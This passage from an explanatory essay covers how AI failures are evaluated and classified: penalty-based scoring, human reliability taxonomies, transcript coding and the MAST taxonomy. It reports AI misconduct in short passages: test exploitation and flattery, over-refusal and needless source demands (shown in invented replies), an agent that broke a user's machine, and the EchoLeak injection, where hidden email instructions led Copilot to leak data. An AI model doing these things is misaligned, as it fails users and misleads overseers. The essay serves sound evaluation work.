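Other comparisons are closer. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, tested their company's product against Google's and OpenAI's. Google's had the highest accuracy (96.8%, against 94.8% for OpenAI's and 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai's), but OpenAI's came first with a 4-point penalty for each wrong answer, and at every other penalty from 1 to 9. That lead depends partly on a second rule. The researchers counted any answer as wrong, even a true one, on the 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. Without that rule, Google's product would lead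 at a penalty of 1, by about 0.938 to 0.929. So outcome scoring does leave some choices to the researchers. Its defenders can reply that these choices are visible, and that anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the scores.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026 that evaluators also tell the model the penalty, which they call an open rubric. When the instructions said to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy in the ordinary test had been low because it declined to answer many questions, not because it had less knowledge than o4-mini.

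They also tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for guessing, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. The remedy lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With an announced penalty of 1, it rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three improved too. The remedy also helped under an announced penalty of zero, but there the researchers had changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding, so that comparison doesn't test the same remedy. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they had been told the penalty, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

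Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model that does well when the rubric states one may still guess in ordinary conversation. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to measure a related failure, the gap between the score a model gets and the score it would have got by acting on its own stated confidence. Researchers have also begun to train models with this scoring. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) starts from a method that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones by a fixed amount, and gives withheld ones zero.

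### Sixty failures in fourteen categories

Defenders of outcome scores also have a statistical objection to long lists of error categories. If an evaluator reads 60 failed transcripts and sorts them into 14 categories, the average category contains about four cases. A category with six cases makes up 10% of the sample, but its share of all the model's failures could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of this uncertainty, is

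(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 60, it runs from 4.7% to 20.1%. The category might account for one failure in twenty or one in five.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. If a second model had 12 such cases in 60, twice as many as the first, the difference could still be due to chance. An evaluator who compared two identical models on all 14 categories, using the usual 5% threshold for each and treating the categories as independent, would have roughly an even chance of finding at least one false difference. The evaluator would have to read about 860 failures to estimate the share of a 10% category to within two percentage points. An outcome score uses every question, failed or not, and costs far less per case. With 4,326 questions, GPT-5-mini's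 error rate of 20.8% is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

But this argument counts against any fine division, including divisions of outcome scores. The 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* come to about 143 per topic, so a model's 39% accuracy on one topic would be uncertain by about 8 points in each direction. In a study by Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product answered 12 of the 54 questions it should have declined (22.2%, with an interval from 13.2% to 34.9%). Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the 54 were 18 questions asked three times each, and a system that answers a question once is likely to answer it again.

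The argument also concerns how common a failure is, not whether it exists. A type that makes up 10% of all failures has about a 0.2% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60 failures. Sixty transcripts are too few to rank models by category, but they are enough to show that a model repeatedly asks for unnecessary sources.

### Failures that finer scores catch and miss

| Failure | Does a divided outcome score catch it? |
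|---|---|
| Rejecting true claims | Yes, if the test contains enough true claims |
| Rejecting true claims of one particular kind | Yes, once somebody has labelled the claims by kind |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Yes, with three-way grading |
| Needlessly demanding a source | Only as "withheld", together with justified refusals |
| Breaking a rule on the way to the right result | Only if the breach leaves a trace in the final state |
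| Reaching a right answer by faulty reasoning | Generally not |

Someone has to choose each division, and they usually choose it because they already suspect a failure. Lai's gap appeared only because Lai had sorted the articles by genre. Software could try hundreds of divisions instead, but many of the gaps it found would be due to chance, and it could only use labels that somebody had attached. For example, no existing label would have marked the questions on which a model demands a source.

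Three-way grading doesn't help with that failure either. Jackson and colleagues illustrate "not attempted" with a model that is asked for the heating value of coke and replies that it can't be certain "without checking a reliable source or table". The model may not know the figure, or it may know it and be stalling, but the grade is the same. Do Rosario and colleagues ran into this with their own product, where a third of the failures in pilot runs were refusals to answer although the answer was in the retrieved text. They found this only by looking at that text, because a refusal scores zero whether or not the answer was there.

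Researchers can divide "withheld" further by building the reasons into the test. Muhamed and colleagues wrote questions with six kinds of defect, such as contradictory facts or a false premise, and required models to give the matching code when they refused. GPT-4o was good at noticing that something was wrong but identified the right defect only 54.1% of the time. But the researchers had to choose the six kinds before they could write the questions, so they were already using a taxonomy, and the outcome score only counted the results. Their taxonomy also has no category for a needless demand for a source.

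Clever test design can expose some bad processes behind right answers in the same way. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, and 33 of those answers were true. An accuracy score counts all 33 as successes, but because the researchers knew what the documents lacked, they could see that the product must have drawn on something other than the documents it was supposed to use. Artificial Analysis tests agents on office tasks in simulated applications. Software checks the final state of the applications, and a task scores zero if the agent has changed something it should have left alone. This catches an agent that deletes the wrong record, but not one that invents a refund policy while talking to a customer and leaves the database correct.

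## The case for categories drawn from a theory of error

An evaluator who divides a score more finely has to guess in advance which failures to look for. Human reliability analysts had the same problem in nuclear plants. They did not want to wait for enough accidents to learn from, so they worked out the possible errors beforehand from a description of the task and a theory of how people carry it out. Some evaluators want to predict the errors of AI models in the same way.

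### Errors as departures from a procedure

Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories developed the first method to come into wide use, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sorts errors into five kinds. A person may leave out a step (an error of omission), perform it incorrectly (an error of commission), add an act that doesn't belong, perform steps out of order, or perform one too early or too late. Swain and Guttmann count the last three as errors of commission too, but list them separately because they often have different causes.

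None of these counts as an error unless it harms the system or could harm it. An operator who scratches an itch has added an act to the procedure, but the act does not harm the reactor. By the same test, a chatbot that asks for a source has added an act, which is an error only if the user loses something by it.

The basic measure in THERP is a simple proportion:

Human error probability = errors of a given type / opportunities for that error

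The false-rejection rate has the same form, with true claims as the opportunities.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, show how analysts use the categories. The analysts visit the plant and question operators until they fully understand each task. They break the task into steps, list the likely errors at each step and look up a probability for every error. Then they adjust the probabilities for the expected working conditions.

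In one example, operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant. A senior operator in the control room has to order work elsewhere in the plant. A junior operator then has to check one valve, check and open a group of others, and isolate the pump rooms. Forgetting any of these four tasks counts as a failure.

| Omission | Normal conditions | With stress and protective clothing | With a colleague's reminders as well |
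|---|---|---|---|
| Senior operator doesn't order the work | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Junior operator doesn't check the single valve | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Junior operator doesn't check and open the group of valves | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Junior operator doesn't isolate the pump rooms | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one omission (hand calculation) | 3.9% | 13.3% | 12.4% |

Stress doubles every probability, and hot, uncomfortable protective clothing doubles the junior operator's again. In the last column, a colleague catches the senior operator's omission about half the time. The bottom row is 1 minus the product of the four chances of success. With stress and protective clothing, this is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.133.

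The distinction between omission and commission matters because different factors make each more likely. The analysts look up the probability of an omission by the kind of instructions, and it is 0.01 for a long written procedure without boxes to tick. They look up the probability of a commission by the equipment. For misreading an exact value, it is 0.001 on a digital display, 0.003 on a dial, 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.01 on a graph. A checklist would therefore do little for an operator who keeps misreading a graph.

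In the control-room part of the example, the two most likely errors were misreading a chart recorder and misreading a graph. Bell and Swain calculate that a digital display and a clearer graph would raise the chance of success from 92.7% to 95.8%.

These figures look more precise than they are. Most of the probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and the uncertainty ranges are based on judgement. The figures also mostly concern people following rules. Bell and Swain had much less information about operators who misjudge the situation or choose the wrong response, although they acknowledge that such errors can matter a lot.

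Swain and Guttmann also describe patterns that appear when people repeat a task many times, and one resembles the difference between fact-checkers A and B. An inspector who worries about safety may reject good welds that are close to the limit, while one who worries about production may accept slightly bad ones. Swain and Guttmann call this "inspector flinching" and recommend prompt, specific feedback. When skilled operators make rare errors, they think it is pointless to tell the operators to be more careful. They would rather collect many such errors and look for the conditions that produced them.

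### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Omission and commission describe an error as an observer sees it. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, wanted to know how skilled operators process information. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), his earlier work included designing a reactor's control room and studying how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits.

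Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols*, distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill-based level, they act smoothly with little conscious attention, as when steering a car on a familiar road. At the rule-based level, they recognise a situation and apply a rule they have learned. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so they have to reason from what they know about how the system works.

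The British psychologist James Reason built a theory of error on these levels. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter from 2008, sorts errors by asking about the person's intentions:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, this was an involuntary action and not an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip (a failure to carry out the plan properly) or a lapse (a failure of memory).
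3. Did the plan achieve its goal? If not, it was probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.

Slips and lapses mostly happen during routine work. Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. Reason gives a medical example of each. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic dose makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose makes a knowledge-based mistake.

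Three of these four errors produce a wrong dose, so someone who recorded only the dose could not tell them apart. They need different remedies, though. Training would help the junior doctor but not the doctor who misplaced a decimal point.

Violations are deliberate departures from a rule, and they overlap with the other types. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage and assume that staff who depart from a procedure on purpose believe their own method is better or the official one is unnecessary.

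Reason also argues that when inattention, forgetting or ignorance leaves an action incompletely specified, the mind falls back on whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting. About 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker on a route he normally drove in a single-decker and drove it under a low railway bridge, killing six people. An investigator who accepts this theory would look hardest at routine tasks in which one detail has changed.

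Language models make errors that at least look similar. In the belief test described earlier, models often said whether a statement was true when the user had asked only "Do I believe that?" Questions about truth are presumably much more common in their training data. An evaluator could look for more such failures by changing one detail of a familiar task.

Reason's types are harder to apply than his examples suggest. Johnson's lecture slide *Rasmussen* lists incorrect recall of the correct rule as a rule-based error, whereas Reason treats failure to recall something known as a kind of lapse. Two raters using these sources could put the same case in different categories, so a codebook would have to specify which category applies.

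### Separating what happened from why

Erik Hollnagel argued in 1993 that earlier schemes had mixed the manifestations of errors with their causes. An omission, for example, is a manifestation that a lapse can cause. In Reason's account, a person may omit a step because the plan never included it, because the intention faded from memory, because something went wrong while carrying out the plan, or because a check failed to reveal the gap. If "omission" and "lapse" appear in the same list, a rater can correctly assign both to one event.

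Hollnagel therefore proposed listing symptoms, or error modes, separately from causes. In the version that Bolton (2017) reproduces, the simplest modes include starting an action too early or too late. Hollnagel's later Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, has eight groups of modes.

| Error mode | What goes wrong | Invented example from an AI agent's run |
|---|---|---|
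| Timing | The action comes too early, too late or not at all | It sends a report before its search has finished |
| Duration | The action lasts too long or not long enough | It stops reading a file halfway through |
| Sequence | Steps are missing, repeated or out of order | It deletes the old files before checking the backup |
| Object | The action affects the wrong thing | It refunds the wrong customer |
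| Direction | The action goes the wrong way | It adds a discount to the price instead of subtracting it |
| Distance or magnitude | The action goes too far or not far enough | It refunds $500 instead of $50 |
| Speed | The action is too fast or too slow | It sends requests faster than a website allows |
| Force | The action is too strong or too weak | No clear equivalent |

A rater can assign most of these by comparing the transcript with the task. To explain them, the investigator uses CREAM's tables of causes, which cover the person, the technology and the organisation. Each cause has its own list of possible causes, so the investigator works backwards from one to the next until the evidence runs out.

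Suppose an operator shuts off the wrong pump, which is an error of object. The operator may have misidentified the pump because its label was misleading, and the label may have been misleading because nobody was responsible for checking labels after repairs. The investigator needs separate evidence for each causal link. If the label turns out to have been correct, the investigator has to go back and consider another possible cause.

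Analysts can also use CREAM to predict how reliably people will perform, based on ratings of nine working conditions such as training and the time available.

### Looking behind the operator

Aviation accident investigators also wanted categories for the people and decisions that influenced the pilot. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) on Reason's view that serious accidents usually involve failures at several levels of an organisation. Its standard version has 19 categories across four levels.

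| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; poor crew coordination; poor personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
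| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

If an exhausted pilot misjudges the height of the runway, an investigator might record both a perceptual error and an adverse physiological state. The same accident might also involve a supervisor who scheduled too many flights (planned inappropriate operations) and an airline that had cut its staff (resource management). Investigators using HFACS can therefore assign a failure to more than one category when there is evidence for each. Studies of whether raters apply the categories consistently have had mixed results.

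The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive basis for human reliability analysis* (2016) focuses instead on how operators think. Based on a review of research in psychology and related fields, it divides an operator's work into five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. For each function, it identifies the immediate causes of failure, the mental mechanisms behind them and the conditions that affect those mechanisms. For example, an operator might not notice an alarm because thirty others were sounding and human attention is limited. An engineer can't change that limit but can reduce the number of alarms.

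The number of functions varies with the method. Chang and Xing describe a general method based on the same review that has only four. Another NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, has five, the fifth being coordination between teams. Psychology may give analysts good reason to separate noticing from deciding, but it evidently doesn't settle how many categories they need.

The International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study tested how well such methods predict what people will do. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would handle emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and the organisers compared the predictions with the performance of 14 crews. The teams' probability estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Many teams also missed what made a task difficult for the crews, which is more worrying for a taxonomy than an inaccurate probability.

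In a follow-up study at an American training simulator, several teams used the same method but reached different results, largely because they had analysed the situation differently. A theory doesn't make up for a poor understanding of the task. However, the teams were predicting behaviour they hadn't seen, which is harder than labelling a finished transcript.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Someone who reads transcripts can find only failures that have already happened. If one kind makes up 1% of a model's failures, an evaluator who reads 60 of those failures at random has a 55% chance of never seeing it. An analyst with a list of error modes can start before the agent has run. For each step of the task, the analyst asks what would happen if the agent skipped it, repeated it or applied it to the wrong file. This is the strongest reason to begin with a theory, especially when a failure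 would be rare but very harmful.

The categories also point to remedies, as with the chart recorder and the graph. In its final edition, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Laboratories, lists as its second purpose helping readers recognise equipment, procedures and policies that make errors more likely, so that they can consider improvements. When a model gives 40 wrong answers about medicine, a developer who learns that it never opened the attached file in 30 of those cases knows what to work on as well as where the model failed.

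But analysts can list only the departures they think of, and they usually think of departures from a described procedure. Bell and Swain say analysts seldom consider extraneous acts. Analysts may predict that an operator will choose a wrong switch, but usually not which one or what it will do to the plant. That limitation is tolerable in a control room with a fixed set of switches, but an AI agent with access to a computer has far more possible actions.

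Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An analyst listing the ways the task "connect to my computer" could fail would have included a failed connection and a connection to the wrong machine, but would have been much less likely to include the changes this agent made.

### The charge of hindsight

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, object that classifying errors often explains nothing. An investigator who knows that a plane crashed can easily see what the pilot should have noticed. Calling the pilot's failure to notice it a "perceptual error" restates in technical language what the investigator already knew. Because the label sounds like an explanation, the investigator stops before finding out why the pilot's actions made sense at the time.

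One premise of *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report by Woods and colleagues, is that investigators should treat an erroneous action as a starting point. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, links this change of outlook to Dekker's contrast between an "old view" and a "new view" of human error. It also warns that the term "human error" can have unintended consequences for safety and justice.

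Swain and Guttmann recognised part of the problem in 1980. They describe "forensic limits", which people define after an accident to assign blame. Someone argues that the operator should have known the act was dangerous, and concludes that the operator exceeded the limits of safe performance. They call this reasoning "usually circular".

Defenders of HFACS and CREAM can reply that their methods lead the investigator beyond the operator. Someone using HFACS has to look at staffing and supervision before closing the case. Dekker answers that this only moves the judgement up the hierarchy, because "inadequate supervision" is also a verdict made in hindsight, about a manager instead of an operator.

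Dekker seems right about categories that contain a verdict, such as "inadequate" or "poor". His objection is much weaker against "performed step 4 before step 3", which a rater can record without knowing what happened next. Outcomes are also a poor guide to the seriousness of an error. As Reason points out, switching on the wrong kitchen appliance and moving the wrong control in a reactor can be the same kind of slip.

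Evaluators of AI models can guard against hindsight bias better than accident investigators can, because they have many runs of the same task, including successful ones. They can hide the outcomes from the raters. If the raters then find "poor decisions" as often in successful runs as in failed ones, the category doesn't explain the failures. Evaluators can also change one condition and run the task again, which investigators can't do with a plane crash.

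### From human operators to AI agents

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI agents so that it could be used to investigate harmful incidents. They group possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from the agent's development and include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and users). Contextual factors are conditions of the particular run, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. Ezell and colleagues take these four types of cognitive error from work by the NRC's Jing Xing and others.

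They illustrate the cognitive errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

- It overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate (observation).
- It doesn't realise that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding).
- It builds its own form for card details when a safer component is available (decision-making).
- It leaves out error handling as it writes the code (action execution).

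Classifying a real case can be much harder. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker obtain private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues identify a system factor (the scaffolding didn't filter out the instructions) and a contextual factor (the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read). They offer two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised the difference and obeyed the attacker anyway.

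The public information isn't enough to tell which it was. Investigators would need the full logs and the model's written reasoning, and Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action. EchoLeak is their only full case study, and they don't test whether two investigators would classify it the same way.

System factors can be just as hard to establish. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. The company later suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem, an explanation nobody could have learned from a transcript.

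Ezell and colleagues present the categories mainly as a source of hypotheses, and the categories are more convincing in that role. If an agent asks the user for a source when it could have looked the claim up, its developer could use the framework to list possible causes and a test for each, as in this invented example.

| Possible cause | Category | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooked its search tool | Observation | Point out the tool in the request |
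| It mistook a request for proofreading for a request to check facts | Understanding | State the task more explicitly |
| It knew about the tool but chose to ask the user first | Decision-making | Tell it to search before asking |
| The search tool was not working | Context: tools | Check the tool's log |
| Its instructions said to ask users for the text of web pages | System: system prompt | Remove the instruction and rerun the task |
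| Its training rewarded too much caution | System: feedback | Compare versions trained on different feedback |

The tests don't separate the causes perfectly, since pointing out the search tool might also change the behaviour of a model that had already noticed it. But each row leads to a different repair, which an evaluator could not identify from the label "needless source demand" alone.

Only some categories from human reliability analysis make sense for a model. Hollnagel's observable modes carry over best, because raters can apply them without knowing what happens inside the model. The upper levels of HFACS also carry over, because the people who train and deploy models have budgets, deadlines and managers. THERP's idea of adjusting error rates for conditions is useful too, but its numbers don't apply to models. The fact that stress doubles an operator's error rate is no reason to think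 that anything doubles a model's, so evaluators would have to measure the effect of a long conversation or a faulty tool for each model.

Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes depends on intention, which is harder to establish in a model than in a person. A written plan can sometimes stand in for intention. If an agent's plan is to delete file A and its command deletes file B, a rater can record that the action departed from the plan. Without a visible plan, the rater has little basis for choosing between a slip and a mistake.

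Rasmussen argued that goal-directed behaviour can depend on experience from earlier attempts rather than on feedback during the current one. Training a model by rewarding successful attempts works in much the same way. A rater could therefore say what an action is for, in this limited sense, without assuming that the model had a goal in mind during the run. Ezell and colleagues similarly say that "cognitive error" refers to observable flaws and doesn't imply a human-like mental state.

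Their detailed list is less careful about memory. One item is "Forgets or gets distracted from goal(s)", but "forgets" can describe two failures that need different fixes. If the software had cut the instruction from the text the model was processing to save space, the developer should fix the scaffolding. If the instruction was still there and the model acted against it, that fix wouldn't help. A codebook should replace "forgets" with "instruction no longer available" and "instruction available but not followed".

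Violations raise the same difficulty as slips. A rater can usually establish that an agent had a rule and broke it, as the customer-service agents described earlier did, but not that it did so deliberately. Most transcripts therefore support only the label "broke a stated rule". Occasionally the evidence is better. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about exploiting flaws in their tests before doing so, and "violation" seems a fair label for that.

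## The case for categories drawn from reading transcripts

A list of failures drawn from theory can include only those that someone has already imagined. Evaluators can instead read transcripts first and then sort the failures they find into categories, using a method that sociologists developed in the 1960s.

### Coding a record step by step

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out the approach in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). They wanted to develop theories from data, and they called the result grounded theory. Most writers on sociological method at the time were concerned with collecting accurate facts and testing theories against them.

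Its central technique is constant comparison, in which the researcher compares each newly coded remark with earlier ones in the same category. Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, illustrates it with nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young". He coded these as judgements of "social loss", meaning how much the patient's family, occupation or society would lose. By comparing them, he noticed that care tended to vary with the perceived loss, and that nurses revised their judgement as they learned more about a patient. After coding three or four remarks for a category, he stopped to write a memo while his ideas were fresh.

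For someone reading AI transcripts, the work comes down to eight steps:

1. Choose a first batch of transcripts. Grounded theorists don't fix the whole sample in advance. In a passage that *Theoretical Sampling and Saturation* quotes, Glaser and Strauss have the analyst code some data and then decide "what data to collect next".
2. Label passages in your own words (open coding).
3. Compare each new passage with earlier ones under the same label, and write memos.
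4. Group the labels into a smaller set of categories (many researchers call this axial coding).
5. Write a codebook. For coders to apply it reliably, according to *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, each code needs clear cases, marginal cases and non-cases.
6. Look for counter-examples, or "negative cases". Glaser had concluded that nurses judged social loss mainly by age, until he came across an 85-year-old woman whose death they considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".
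7. Stop when new transcripts no longer add or change categories. This point is called saturation.
8. Have two people code some of the same transcripts independently. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* gives 10% to 25% of the data as a common amount. Disagreement may mean that definitions are unclear, that codes overlap or are missing, or that the coders need more training.

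Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend a shorter version to software developers. One person who knows the subject reads at least 30 transcripts, takes notes on each, and groups the notes. An AI agent then searches the remaining transcripts for similar failures, which the person accepts or rejects. About 100 varied transcripts are usually enough. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each transcript, since one error often causes the next. This saves time but distorts the counts. A transcript in which an agent misreads a request and later skips a check is counted only as a misreading, so failures that tend to happen late will look rarer than they are.

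### Eight replies from an invented model

In this invented example, a model without web search replies to eight users who each make a true claim. The last column contains a coder's first labels.

| No. | True claim and request | Reply | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Octopuses have three hearts. Why? | "Octopuses have one heart." | Says the claim is false |
| 2 | The council approved a new bridge last week. Write a headline. | "This is unverified, so I can't write the headline." | Calls it unverified and stops |
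| 3 | Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Put that in a sentence for a classroom poster. | "Please send me a source for this first." | Wants a source for a textbook fact |
| 4 | A certain village had 412 inhabitants in 1871. Add this to an encyclopedia entry. | "Which record gives 412? The entry will have to cite it." | Asks where an obscure figure comes from |
| 5 | The Great Fire of London was in 1666. Correct the spelling in this paragraph about it. | Corrects the spelling and suggests adding a source for the date | Does the task, mentions a source |
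| 6 | Honey keeps for years. Can I eat this three-year-old jar? | "Some people say honey keeps, but I can't confirm it." | Neither accepts nor rejects |
| 7 | Everest is 8,849 metres high. Write a caption for a printed atlas. | "Which survey is that from? I have also seen 8,848." | Asks about a figure that varies |
| 8 | Sound travels faster in water than in air. Why? | Explains why | Accepts and answers |

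The coder might first group replies 3, 4, 5 and 7 because they all mention sources, then separate reply 5 after comparing them. The user in reply 5 has a corrected paragraph and can ignore the suggestion, while the other three users have nothing yet. Replies 2 and 6 are worded differently but belong together because both leave the user without an answer and without knowing how to get one. The coder ends up with four groups: the model rejects the claim (1), withholds help without a way forward (2 and 6), asks for a source before helping (3, 4 and 7), or helps (5 and 8).

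The third group still mixes a sensible request with a silly one, so the codebook has to separate them. Two of its entries might look like this:

| | False rejection | Needless source demand |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The reply treats a true claim as false or not credible | The reply withholds an answer or assent until the user supplies a source, although the claim is well established or the task does not call for one |
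| Include | Flat denials; "this is probably just a rumour" | Asking for a source before proofreading, or before using a textbook fact |
| Exclude | "I can't confirm this", unless the reply also suggests that the claim is untrue | Doing the task and also suggesting a source; asking for evidence that the finished work has to cite |
| Clear case | Reply 1 | Reply 3 |
| Non-cases | Replies 2 and 6 | Replies 4 and 5 |

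Reply 7 is the borderline case. Some reference works give Everest's height as 8,848 and others as 8,849, and the caption depends on the choice, so the request for a source may be reasonable even though the height is well known. The codebook doesn't define "well established", so the coder adds a boundary rule that a claim is well established if standard reference works agree on it as the user stated it. Under this rule, reply 7 is not a needless source demand, though it would have been one if the user had said only that Everest is the highest mountain above sea level. The coder now has to check the earlier replies against the new rule, but none changes category.

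Suppose the coder has also written a memo after reply 3: "The model asks for sources for textbook facts." Reply 8 is a counter-example, since the model accepted a textbook fact and explained it. Perhaps the model asks for sources only when it is writing for other people, as in replies 3, 4 and 7. Eight replies are too few to settle that, so the coder next needs to collect replies involving textbook facts in both private and published work.

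This coder already knew about false rejection. Someone who had never heard of it might have put replies 1, 2 and 6 in a single group called "unhelpful". In abductive coding, researchers openly start from an existing theory, look for records that don't fit it, and revise the categories until they explain those records. For example, a coder could start with Swain and Guttmann's category of adding an act that doesn't belong in the procedure. Replies 3 and 5 would both fall under it, but only the user in reply 3 is stuck, so the coder would split the category according to whether the model withholds its help. Glaser describes an older, related method called analytic induction, in which researchers repeatedly test a theory of causes against cases that contradict it. Abductive coding is faster than open coding, but coders may see mainly what the theory leads them to look for.

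### Knowing when to stop reading

Researchers disagree about what saturation means. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four meanings in the literature. For Glaser and Strauss, a category is saturated when more data no longer help the researcher develop its properties. Others define saturation as the point when no new codes appear, when there are enough examples of categories chosen in advance, or when interviewees start repeating what earlier ones said.

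A coder might keep finding cases where the model needlessly demands sources, and see no new category for weeks, but still not know when the model does this. The coding would be saturated in the sense that new categories have stopped appearing, but not in the sense that the coder understands the existing ones. Most AI studies claim only the first kind of saturation.

Even that claim is, as Saunders and colleagues put it, "a predictive statement about the unobserved based on the observed". *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes one attempt to measure saturation, which divides the number of themes found so far by the number found in the entire sample. This ratio always reaches 100% at the end, however many themes the sample missed.

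A little probability gives a more useful answer. Suppose an evaluator reads n randomly chosen failures in a row, each with one kind of error, and none needs a new category. With 95% confidence, all the kinds still unseen make up no more than this share of failures:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 9.5% for 30 failures and about 3% for 100. After 30 uneventful transcripts, it is therefore reasonable to start fixing the common problems, but not to rule out rare ones.

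### Whether coders have to agree

The last of the eight steps is the most disputed. Glaser wrote in 1965 that constant comparison does not guarantee that two analysts will reach the same results. He accepted some vagueness because it helps people have ideas, and left testing to stricter methods later. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) ask when agreement statistics are appropriate at all in research on how people use computers.

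*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* calls it a misperception that qualitative analysis requires statistics on agreement between coders. Critics point out that coders can learn to apply a code consistently even if it doesn't correspond to anything important. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* argues more narrowly that if the only people who agree are those who wrote the codebook, a statistic risks creating "the illusion of rigor", since nobody knows whether an outsider could use the codebook. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), however, argues that checking agreement makes an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate.

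*Collaborative coding in inductive content analysis* distinguishes analyses that count things, which need agreement statistics, from interpretive ones, which can rely on showing readers the texts and the reasoning. AI evaluators can usually use this distinction to decide whether they need agreement statistics. An evaluator who reports that 12% of failures were needless demands for sources is counting, and so needs them. When a developer reads 30 transcripts to decide what to fix next, the analysis is interpretive, and one well-informed reader is enough.

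### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

The best-known AI taxonomy built by reading transcripts is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which examines why several agents working together often do little better than one. One system they studied, ChatDev, has agents play the staff of a software company, from chief executive to tester.

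Six experts read just over 150 transcripts from five systems, labelling failures without a preset list of categories, until further reading produced no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five transcripts, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, added, merged or removed categories. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

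| Failure mode | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** |
| Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Repeats steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.4%** |
| Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
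| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Withholds information from another agent | 0.85% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** |
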